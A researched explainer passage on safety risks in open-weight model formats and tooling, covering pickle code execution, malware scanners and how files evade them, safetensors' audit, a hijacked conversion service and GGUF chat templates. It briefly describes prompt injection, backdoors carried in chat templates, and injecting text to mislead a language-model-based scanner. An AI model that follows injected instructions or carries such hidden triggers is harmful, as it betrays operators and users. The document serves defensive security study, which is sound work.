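# Safety consequences of informal conventions in open model formats and tooling

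## What a model release contains, and how a convention takes hold

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The people who publish these models seldom know the people who run them, so both depend on shared conventions about what each file is called, what it contains and what a program should do with it. Formal bodies adopted very few of these conventions. Most began as a habit of one software project that others copied. Some affect safety because they let a downloaded file run commands on the machine that opens it, or let text pass for an instruction from the model's operator.

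A hub is a site where people publish and download model files, and Hugging Face runs the largest. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 1.86 million models on it in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Each model has its own repository, a folder of files with a record of past versions.

### The files in one repository

The repository for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Qwen group at the Chinese company Alibaba, is fairly typical. It holds fourteen files and takes up 9.34 GB.

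| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Two files ending in `.safetensors` | 5.33 GB and 3.99 GB | The weights |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 76.2 kB | A list of which weights are in which file |
| `config.json` | 3.16 kB | The model's type and dimensions |
| `tokenizer.json`, `vocab.json`, `merges.txt` | 12.8 MB, 6.72 MB, 3.35 MB | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting up text |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 16.7 kB | Settings for the tokenizer |
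| `chat_template.jinja` | 7.76 kB | A small program that turns a conversation into one text |
| `preprocessor_config.json`, `video_preprocessor_config.json` | 390 and 385 bytes | Settings for images and video |
| `README.md` | 77.7 kB | The documentation page, or model card |
| `LICENSE` | 11.5 kB | Terms of use |
| `.gitattributes` | 1.57 kB | Settings for the version-control system |

The weights are the numbers that training produced. They come as tensors, which are grids of numbers with a fixed shape, and each tensor has a name so programs can find it.

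A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, single symbols) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a row of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Qwen's model card lists an embedding table with 248,320 rows, some of them padding, and 2,560 numbers in each row. That makes about 636 million numbers, in addition to those in the model's 32 layers. The tokenizer and the weights have to match, because token numbers from another model's tokenizer might still look valid but would point to the wrong rows.

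The README is the only file in the folder that people are meant to read from top to bottom. About two thirds of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a model card. The median card was 2,073 characters long, and Qwen's is more than thirty times that length.

The layout can change even between releases from the same developer. Qwen's earlier Qwen3-8B repository has no `chat_template.jinja` because the template was then stored in `tokenizer_config.json`. It does have a `generation_config.json`, which contains settings for producing text and is missing from the newer repository. No rule required Qwen to make either change.

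### From download to first answer

A runtime is the program that loads a model's files and produces its answers. Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp are widely used runtimes. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes what happens after an operator runs a single command containing a model's name.

vLLM begins with `config.json`, and takes the presence of that file as the sign that the model exists. It reads a field called `model_type` to choose how to interpret the rest, applies some patches for historical quirks, and then looks up another field, `architectures`, in a registry of its own. For the older model Qwen2-7B this field contains the string `Qwen2ForCausalLM`, and vLLM has a piece of code under exactly that name. If the registry has no matching entry, vLLM does not support the model. Other runtimes work in much the same way: according to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026),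 most of them support a known list of architectures and have a separate loader for each.

So a typical repository contains numbers and a name, and the operator's machine already has the code that builds a network from them. But a repository can also include its own Python code, which vLLM will import if the operator has turned on an option called `trust_remote_code`. vLLM's documentation warns that this can cause arbitrary code execution, meaning that a file or an input makes a computer run commands of an attacker's choice.

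The tokenizer and the weights come next. For the weights, vLLM looks first for safetensors files, which consist of a short text header and raw numbers. If it finds none, it loads older PyTorch files. These use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and can run code as they load.

Once the model is in memory, a user can send it a question. The sample code on Qwen's page puts the question in a list of messages, each with content and a role, such as "user". The chat template joins the list into one text, with markers between the messages and an opening for the reply at the end. The tokenizer turns that text into token numbers. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the runtime picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence. This process repeats for at most 40 new tokens in Qwen's sample. The answer directly follows the question in the resulting sequence,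 so the last line of the sample counts off the input tokens and discards them before turning the rest back into words.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that models have no native understanding of who is speaking and learn in training to treat certain markers as boundaries between speakers. A web page that the model fetches ends up in the same sequence as its operator's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model is supposed to read as data, so that the model obeys them. A backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose, such as the presence of a certain phrase, while the model otherwise acts normally. Research on backdoors has concentrated on the weights, but other files in a release can also carry them.

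### Who handles the files

Fogel and colleagues write that developers of large models typically release the weights at full precision and leave it to others to produce the compressed files that most people run. This compression, called quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. A repackager is a third party who converts or compresses someone else's model and publishes the result.

Several publishers offer their own versions of Qwen3.5-4B. In *Model Card for Qwen3.5-4B (2-bit GGUF)*, leok7v offers one with weights of about two bits each, where Qwen's own files use sixteen. The GGUF format puts the tokenizer and chat template in the same file as the weights, so there are "no sibling files to keep in sync", but also no separate files to inspect. Atomic Chat says in *Qwen3.5 4B GGUF* that it worked directly from Qwen's original weights and that its version is "not a repack of somebody else's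 files". That is a selling point only if repacks of repacks are common, and they seem to be. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of one IBM model over five generations. Such descendants can be quantizations like leok7v's, finetunes (which have had further training), adapters (small sets of extra weights), or merges of several models.

Library authors write the software that saves and loads models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an engineer saves a model with a library and names that library in the documentation, and users load the model with the same library. The saving and loading programs must agree on a format, so the library's author in effect chooses the format for every model saved with it.

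The deployer comes next and runs the model as part of a product or service. The user comes last, types the questions, and normally sees none of these files. Deployers have little evidence to guide their choice of download. Fogel and colleagues observe that high download counts serve as an informal sign of safety, and that nothing verifies whether the template in a repackaged file matches the original. They report that in April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories.

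### What counts as a convention

The usual starting point in philosophy is David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view of a social convention as a regularity that some group widely observes. Wide observance is not enough, since everybody sleeps and sleeping is not a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems, meaning situations in which people do well by matching each other and could match in more than one way. Driving on the right is the standard example. Using the string `Qwen2ForCausalLM` is another, because any other string would have worked if the file and the registry both used it.

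A de facto convention is a practice that most tools and people in a field follow largely because the others do, and that no formal body has required. It is arbitrary only in the weak sense that an alternative would also have worked if everyone had used it, so the choice between two weights formats can be a matter of convention even if one is much safer. One can test for a convention by imagining that one party switches alone to a practice that is just as good in itself. If the party's files then stop working with other people's tools, a convention was in force.

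A formal standard differs from a convention in how it is made. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, requires a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The US government's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies what standards to use, describes such a body in the 2016 revision of its rules. The body must be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, follow due process, allow appeals, and decide by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The previous version, *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998), placed "de facto standards" in a separate category, with industry and company standards, for those the private sector develops outside the full consensus process. The difference is procedural and implies nothing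 about quality or reach. The 2016 revision tells agencies to consider widely used standards from outside the process where no consensus standard will serve.

Anyone can write a specification, but that doesn't oblige others to follow it. ISO (1976), the international standards organisation, defined a technical specification as a document that lays down the characteristics of a product or service. It reserved the word "standard" for a specification that had also gained the general approval of the affected parties and of a recognised body.

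A default setting is narrower still. It is what one program does unless its operator instructs otherwise, and the program's maintainers can change it in the next release. vLLM's preference for safetensors is an example.

A single `config.json` file can involve a formal standard, a convention, a partial specification and a default. The file is written in JSON, a text notation with a formal international standard. That standard covers syntax, such as brackets and quotation marks, but convention determines what the `model_type` field means. vLLM's documentation provides a partial specification by describing how vLLM reads that field. When a field is missing, the runtime may fill in a default.

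GGUF is harder to classify because it has a published specification and a maintainer, the project behind llama.cpp. By Fogel and colleagues' count, it accounts for about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face. It is still a de facto convention, because its force comes from the people and tools that comply with it. If the maintainers rewrote the specification and every other runtime ignored the new text, repackagers would go on making files that those runtimes could open, and the old convention would remain in force. The specification describes the convention and can influence it. GGUF would become a formal standard only if a recognised body took it through a process of the kind OMB describes.

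A default is not the convention if everyone overrides it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the main library for building models, has by default loaded pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of operations. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offer only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that this mode cannot load. Flair, a text-processing library, has such models, so its loading function turns the restriction off. Anyone who calls that function gets unrestricted loading without having asked for it. If every library did the same, restricted loading would remain PyTorch's default, but the convention would be to disable it. At present, restricted loading works for most repositories in the sample, though not for flair's users, who follow that library's practice. A program's default is therefore weak evidence of how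 people use it, and one has to look at the code that calls it.

### How a convention spreads

The economist Farrell (2011) describes four ways products come to work together. Adopters may independently choose the same system, a standards body may negotiate a shared standard, or the field may follow a leader. Incompatible systems may also be connected by converters or by people who use more than one system, which economists call multi-homing.

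All of these except the standards body are easy to find around model files. Pickle spread through separate choices, because it came with Python and was convenient. Qwen's page gives sample commands for vLLM and for SGLang, another runtime, and labels both "OpenAI-compatible API", meaning that requests follow a pattern set by OpenAI, a company known mainly for models that can't be downloaded. Repackagers are converters. Repositories that hold the same weights in both pickle and safetensors are a form of multi-homing, and Kellas and colleagues put downloads of these repositories at 1.70 billion a month.

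Three terms from economics describe what holds such choices in place. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, defines a direct network effect as one where each user gains more from adopting something as more others adopt it, as with telephones. The effect is indirect when the gain comes through a related market. People with GGUF files benefit indirectly from other people's GGUF files, because having many such files gives programmers a reason to write software that opens them. Switching costs arise when changing suppliers would mean repeating an investment made specifically for the old one. For a model format, that could mean converting old files and rewriting the code that loads them. The installed base is the users, and here also the files and programs, already committed to one choice. Pickle's installed base was still large in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues found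 pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories with at least a thousand downloads a month.

How dangerous a convention is depends on what it lets a file or a text do, who relies on it, and what goes wrong when somebody makes a mistake or acts in bad faith. The danger from the `architectures` field is fairly low. The runtime relies on the field, but the field only lets a file pick from code that the runtime already has, which is much less than pickle allows. A wrong entry usually means that the model fails to load.

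## Pickle: a weights file that can run code

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for Python, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine that opens the file. Loading weights from a pickle file therefore runs a small program, and people who download weights from a public hub usually don't know the person who wrote it.

### The pickle machine

Serialization turns an object in a running program into bytes to store or send. Python's pickle module does this by writing instructions for rebuilding the object. In *Never a dill moment* (2021), the security company Trail of Bits explained that a pickle file is a compiled program for a very simple virtual computer, the Pickle Machine. The machine keeps values in a pile called a stack, and each instruction adds something to the top of the pile, takes something off it, or changes what is there.

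*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 pickle instructions. Most of them push a number or a piece of text onto the stack, or gather a few values into a list. Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* lists the five instructions in a file that holds a single line of text. They give the format's version, give the length of what follows, push the text, keep a reference to it in case a later instruction needs it, and stop. The loaded object is whatever is on top of the stack when the machine stops.

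The machine has no instructions for looping, branching or adding numbers, but it can call ordinary Python. The GLOBAL instruction reads the names of a module (a file of Python code) and an object in it, imports the object and pushes it onto the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.

Pickle needs these two instructions because it has to handle types of object its designers didn't know about. A class can define a `__reduce__` method that returns a function and its arguments. When pickle saves an object of that class, it writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, and loading the file calls the function with those arguments.

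### Rebuilding a tensor

PyTorch relies on this mechanism whenever it loads a tensor from a pickle file. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the save function writes a ZIP archive that stores the tensor's raw numbers in their own file and the pickled remainder in `data.pkl`. For a tensor containing 1.0 and 2.0, the numbers are in `data/0`, and `data.pkl` contains roughly the following.

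| Instruction | What happens | Top of the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Python imports PyTorch's function `_rebuild_tensor_v2` | The function |
| Several that push values, then TUPLE | The machine gathers the word "storage", a number type, the file name `0`, the device and the count 2 | A reference to the raw numbers |
| BINPERSID | PyTorch follows the reference and reads `data/0` | The two raw numbers |
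| Several that push values, then TUPLE | The machine adds a starting position, a shape, a stride and two settings used in training | A full set of arguments |
| REDUCE | Python calls `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with those arguments | The finished tensor |
| STOP | The machine hands back the top of the stack | |

The stride is the distance in storage between neighbouring elements, which matters once a tensor has several dimensions. A real model's file repeats these steps for each tensor and collects the results in a dictionary keyed by tensor name.

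The function's name appears in the file as plain text. Ordinary pickle imports whatever that text names without checking it, and REDUCE then calls it. A file with a different name and arguments in the same places could therefore delete files instead of rebuilding tensors.

Hugging Face points out that a pickle file can refer to functions on the user's computer but can't define new ones. The pickle machine also has no loops or decisions. These limits give little protection, because Python comes with functions that run text as code, and that text can contain as many loops and decisions as its author likes. Trail of Bits adds that importing a module runs its top-level code, so GLOBAL can be dangerous even without REDUCE.

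All this happens during loading, before anyone uses the model. The file can still return a working model, in which case the user sees nothing unusual. Removing the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes from the pickle machine would solve the problem, but the machine could then no longer rebuild a tensor.

### Why PyTorch and its users chose it

Besides being convenient, pickle appealed to people because, as Trail of Bits point out, it lets them stop a training run and resume it later, and it can save objects of programmer-defined types. PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default and accepts tensors inside lists, dictionaries and custom structures.

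That flexibility lets people save either the model's weights alone or the whole model object. PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict, the dictionary of names and tensors. Saving the whole object spares the recipient from setting up the architecture first. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that someone who receives only the weights must get the architecture's code from somewhere, and that the same risk returns if that source is untrustworthy.

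Python's documentation has long included the warning "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." That advice is easy to follow when a researcher reloads her own file, but it became much harder to follow when people began publishing such files for anyone to download. Trail of Bits raised the matter with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021 and recommended a safer format. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider more warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from and whether to trust it. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, includes the sentence "Pytorch models are programs", and the maintainers don't count the risks covered by their advice on secure use as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

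Their position is accurate about the technology, but it requires users to make a judgement for which they often have no evidence. For example, a publisher on Hugging Face can sign a file cryptographically, but the signature only proves who uploaded the file, not what it does.

### Malicious files on public hubs

Attackers have exploited pickle's ability to run code. Kellas and colleagues summarise earlier investigations that uncovered pickle files on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials, or opened a reverse shell, which gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Nearly all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the site.

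In a friendly exercise, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz used pickle to run their own code inside the environments where Hugging Face runs models. Hugging Face described the exercise when it announced a partnership with Wiz, and wrote that it had fixed the problems.

By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and recorded 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These issues are scanner alarms, and most alarms about pickle files are false. Even collections of confirmed attacks contain some weak cases. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) re-examined the malicious files that Kellas's team had gathered, ran one in a sandbox and found it harmless. They also describe 24 of the malicious files in their own collection as obvious demonstrations, such as ones that print a message and do no damage. There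 is good evidence that people upload working attacks, but much less evidence of how many users have loaded one.

### Scanners and why their lists are incomplete

People who still want to use pickle files have two main defences. A scanner inspects the file before anyone loads it. A restricted loader opens the file but blocks it from importing or calling any function outside an approved list.

Scanning is possible because Python includes a tool that lists a pickle file's instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face uses this tool to extract the names of everything a file imports, then shows them beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Most scanners work in a similar way and rely heavily on a list of functions known to be dangerous.

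Such a list can never be complete. Trail of Bits, in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), point out that it would have to cover practically every Python library in existence. They uploaded a harmful file to a test repository on Hugging Face to check, and the site's scanners missed it. Kellas and colleagues looked into nine malicious files that one scanner, ModelScan, had passed as clean. Five called functions that weren't on its list. Three called a function that fetched further content, and the harmful part was in there. The last contained an early stop instruction, at which ModelScan gave up reading. (The pickle machine would have stopped there too, so that file could do harm only with help from another.)

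A scanner also has to find the instructions. PyTorch and related libraries accept pickle inside various archives and compressed files. Qin and colleagues tested seven malicious files packed in ways the libraries could open, and three well-known scanners failed to analyse any of them. A file's name alone can also prevent detection. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle under several extensions. Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face uses for pickle, flagged it when the name ended in `.pt` or `.pkl` but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in `.json` or `.keras`.

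Adding more functions to the list catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files. Attackers can use Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to reach functions that the file never names openly. Harmless files use it too. Qin and colleagues found it in an image-recognition model from Ultralytics, where it fetches the method that runs one of the model's components. A scanner that checks only for the name `getattr` can't tell these uses apart.

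### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted loader, now its default for pickle files, is called "weights-only". Its code, in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, reimplements the pickle machine with stricter rules. At GLOBAL, it looks up the name in a fixed table instead of importing it. The table contains PyTorch's tensor and number types, about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors, and a few basic Python types. If the name isn't there and the user hasn't added it, loading stops with an error. At REDUCE, the loader checks the function again before calling it. Four modules that deal with the operating system and the Python interpreter stay blocked even if the user tries to approve something from them.

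The two-number tensor above loads because the table contains every name it uses. Some other harmless models fail to load because their libraries save other types of objects. Kellas and colleagues found 219 popular repositories that were incompatible with this loader. The files in those repositories used 36 different functions and classes that are not in the table, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

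Approving more functions is risky. According to Trail of Bits, an import is safe in any pickle file only if it cannot run code or lead to code running, read or change the parts of an object, get other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. `getattr` fails this test, so a strict list has to reject the Ultralytics model as well as malicious files.

When the loader rejects a file, the error message offers users two ways to continue. They can approve the missing function or turn off the restriction, which "will likely succeed, but it can result in arbitrary code execution". According to the message, users should do either only if they trust the source. But it gives users, who want the model, no new information about the source.

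An approved list also doesn't protect against bugs in the loader. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, records a flaw that let a file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction on. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, which let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code until PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. The October 2025 text of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* had already listed memory corruption as a remaining possibility, and it adds that the restricted mode doesn't guard against files designed to crash or stall the program.

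### PickleBall: an approved list for each library

One way to reject fewer legitimate models is to give each library its own list of what its files may do. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses a library's source code to work out what a legitimate model from that library would need. It starts from the model's class and follows the types of its parts, then produces a list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For one version of YOLO, the image-recognition family that includes the Ultralytics model, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. If a file imports something else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only when something tries to use it.

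The team tested it on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where earlier scanners had identified them, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. A benign model counted as loaded if it gave the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| Tool | Type | Benign models rejected or flagged | Malicious models missed |
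|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the file load | 0 | 40 (47.6%) |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models and blocked every malicious one, typically adding less than 2% to loading time. PyTorch's loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 62.3% of the benign ones. All 95 benign models it rejected came from four of the 16 libraries. The researchers deliberately chose libraries that define their own model classes, so the 37.7% rejection rate is probably too high for pickle files in general. The 15.4% figure for popular pickle-only repositories, mentioned earlier, is a better estimate.

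PickleBall's failures are also concentrated. Of the 51 models it rejected, 44 belonged to the YOLO family, whose files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. The researchers also had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis worked.

PickleBall's perfect score against attacks is impressive, but the test was fairly easy in that the malicious files all called functions that no legitimate model needs, and their makers weren't trying to get past PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether someone could build an attack from permitted functions alone, though they knew of no case.

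### DITTO: looking at how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that examines what a file does with a function as well as the function's name. It uses the real library to find the pickle instructions, which avoids the packaging problem. It then imitates the pickle machine, logging risky imports and calls instead of running them. DITTO drops the routine steps from the log and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether they look like a model being rebuilt or like an attack.

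The test set had 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner managed to analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan caught every attack among the files it could analyse, but its overall score implies that about three in four of its alarms were false. Roughly one file in eleven in this collection was malicious. The share on a hub is far smaller, so nearly every alarm there would be false.

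The poor 99.5% result for Fickling, Trail of Bits' own tool, is for its default list, which permits only a few of Python's built-in types. Trail of Bits also made a list specifically for AI models by reviewing the imports in 3,000 files from popular repositories. In the company's own test, this list passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one, though the company had made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones. A good approved list evidently depends on knowing what clean files contain, and it has to be updated as libraries change.

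DITTO had the best results of the four scanners, with some reservations. Of its 92 malicious files, 83 came from the PickleBall collection and the DITTO team made the other nine, so the two studies tested largely the same attacks. The results also depend on the language model. DITTO normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano instead, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, the demonstrations mentioned above. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. Using a language model also makes prompt injection possible, since an attacker can write text into the file for the model to read. DITTO still recognised the attack when the team tried this in a preliminary test, but one test is weak evidence. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, while the other scanners take a quarter of a second or less.

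### What Hugging Face's labels do

Hugging Face considered banning pickle but decided against it "for now", because it judged many uses low-risk and thought people should be able to use the tools they choose. Instead, it scans uploads with four scanners (ClamAV, Picklescan and tools from Protect AI and JFrog) and labels each file with the most severe result. Using several scanners does help. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a malicious pickle whose extension let it evade Picklescan, the site still labelled it "Unsafe" because two of the other scanners detected it.

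The labels are unreliable in both directions. Qin and colleagues collected the pickle scan results for 8,859 files in popular, recently created repositories. Of these, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face were wrongly flagged. Attacks are rare in popular repositories, so even an excellent scanner would find few there. But users who keep seeing false warnings have good reason to start ignoring them.

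A "Safe" label may mean only that no scanner supported the file's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working attacks in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a secure alternative to pickle for another library. None of the four scanners supported Skops, and the site labelled both files "Safe". In the same team's survey, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub that had scanners.

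Hugging Face says in its documentation that the scan isn't foolproof and that users must check for themselves whether a file is safe. The label is a notice on a web page and doesn't change what the pickle machine does when someone opens the file. A program that fetches a model by name may load it without anyone seeing the page. Hugging Face advises keeping pickle out of production systems and using safetensors.

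## Safetensors and GGUF: weights files limited to data

Hugging Face created safetensors so that people could share weights without pickle. A safetensors file contains only the tensors and a list of their names, types, shapes and positions, and the program that opens it supplies all the code. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and similar runtimes use, works on the same principle but holds much more than weights.

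### The safetensors layout

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header, written in JSON, comes next. The rest of the file contains the raw numbers of all the tensors, packed end to end.

Suppose a model consists of a single 2-by-2 matrix named `w`, which holds the 32-bit numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its header has 57 characters:

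```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

`F32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers. The offsets count from the start of the raw numbers, and the second marks the byte just after the matrix. Four numbers of four bytes each take 16 bytes, so the file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes. When the library saves a file, it also pads the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes. Here it adds seven spaces, which makes the header 64 bytes and the file 88.

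| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The header's length: 64, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8–64 | The 57 characters above |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces |
| 72–75 | The number 1: 0, 0, 128, 63 |
| 76–79 | The number 2: 0, 0, 0, 64 |
| 80–83 | The number 3: 0, 0, 64, 64 |
| 84–87 | The number 4: 0, 0, 128, 64 |

According to its source code (docs.rs, *safetensors/tensor.rs*), the loader opens this file by reading the header length, 64, and checking that it is no more than 100 million and that the file is long enough to hold the header. It then parses the header as JSON and stops if anything is malformed. Next it checks, in order of position, that the first tensor starts at 0 and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ended, which rules out gaps and overlaps. It also calculates how much space each tensor needs. For `w` that is 2 × 2 × 32 bits, or 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. Finally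 it adds 8, 64 and 16 and compares the total with the length of the file.

Loading would fail if the header gave the shape as `[2,3]`, because six numbers need 24 bytes, or if someone added a single byte to the end of the file. But the loader never checks the numbers themselves. It treats `w` only as a label and doesn't import or call anything that the header names.

The library is also small. Hugging Face's documentation lists roughly 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older scientific data format that has had memory bugs. The main source file has since grown to nearly 900 lines, excluding tests, but one person can still read it in an afternoon.

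Safetensors is also fast, because a program can look up a tensor's position and read only the part it needs. According to Hugging Face, this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds. But safetensors can save only tensors and a block of free text called `__metadata__`.

### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library before making it a default. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten problems. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and could not determine the severity of the last.

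The most notable problem was that the loader did not yet compare the tensors' total size with the length of the file, so a file stayed valid if someone appended data to it. This allows a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. Programs that read ZIP archives look for the table of contents at the end of a file, so a ZIP archive still opens with a safetensors file in front of it. Some model formats, including one from the Keras library, are ZIP archives, so one program could load a polyglot as a harmless safetensors model while another loaded a backdoored Keras model from the same file. The auditors built polyglots with four other formats, and their PDF report was also a ZIP archive containing the examples.

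JSON caused a similar problem. Its standard doesn't specify what a program should do when a name appears twice. Hugging Face's loader rejected such headers, but Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser keeps the first, so two loaders could get different tensors from the same file. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format and adding a version number and a signature (a few fixed bytes that identify the file type). The current description of the format still uses JSON and includes neither addition. It forbids duplicate names, with the comment that "Not all parsers may respect this."

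The auditors returned in April and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The loader now rejected appended data and checked for arithmetic overflow. Some of the other fixes were better documentation. To fix the remaining problem, the auditors wanted the loader to reject tensors with no elements. Hugging Face made that change and then reversed it, because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors and files containing them would have stopped loading.

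EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, and acknowledges that nobody can prove that no flaws exist. That's a fair summary of the audit's findings on the loader, but the announcement doesn't mention the tool for converting old files, where the auditors found a way to run arbitrary code.

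### Converting old files

To write a safetensors header, a converter needs each tensor's name, type and shape. A PyTorch file stores the raw numbers separately but records this information only as pickle instructions, so the converter must first run those instructions, or at least interpret them.

Hugging Face's conversion script loaded models with unrestricted pickle, so a malicious model could run code on the machine that converted it. The script's documentation correctly described the output as "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it", but didn't warn about the input. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended PyTorch's restricted loader as the long-term solution. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors counted the problem as resolved.

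They had left its severity open because they didn't know whether Hugging Face's site was running the script. By the following year, it was. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the security company HiddenLayer in February 2024, examined a hosted service built on the same script. Anyone could ask the service to convert a model in any public repository, and an official bot would then propose the new file to the repository's owner. The warning appeared only when someone ran the script from a command line.

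HiddenLayer submitted a specially made model to the service and got its own code to run there, with access to the bot's credentials. An attacker could have used the credentials to propose changes in the bot's name to any repository, or could have altered the service to tamper with models that other people submitted later. HiddenLayer didn't take the credentials, and it offered no evidence that anyone else had. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft were among the organizations that had accepted contributions from it.

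Conversion is still worth doing, because after one careful conversion nobody else has to open the pickle file. A restricted loader removes most of the danger. For files it can't handle, the converter can run in an isolated environment that holds no credentials and is wiped after each model. The hosted service ran in a container, but the container held the bot's credentials and kept running between conversions.

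### GGUF: more data in one file

GGUF comes from ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp. According to the GGUF specification, *gguf.md*, the project's earlier formats didn't record a model's architecture, and adding a new setting could make existing files unreadable. GGUF instead stores settings as named entries and aims to put everything needed to load a model in one file.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
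| Header | The letters `GGUF`, the format's version (now 3), and the numbers of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named entries for the architecture, dimensions, vocabulary, licence and so on |
| Tensor list | The name, shape, type and position of each tensor |
| Padding | Zeros, normally up to a multiple of 32 bytes |
| Tensor data | The weights, often quantized |

A GGUF file with the same matrix and a single metadata entry giving the architecture as `llama` would need 110 bytes before the padding. The weights would start at byte 128 and end at byte 144. A real model's metadata is much larger because it includes the whole vocabulary. GGUF also has a signature at the start and a version number, both of which Trail of Bits wanted for safetensors.

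As with safetensors, a GGUF loader gets the weights by reading a list and fetching bytes, without running code from the file. But one optional metadata entry, `tokenizer.chat_template`, contains a program. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* points out that the template language, Jinja, has loops and conditions, so a chat application has to include an interpreter for it. The interpreter is much more restricted than Python, but the template still determines the text that the model reads. The specification also discusses a possible extension that would store a model's computation graph (the sequence of operations that turns input into output) in the file. A runtime could then run architectures it has no code for, but GGUF would be somewhat less of a pure data format.

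### Bytes after the last tensor

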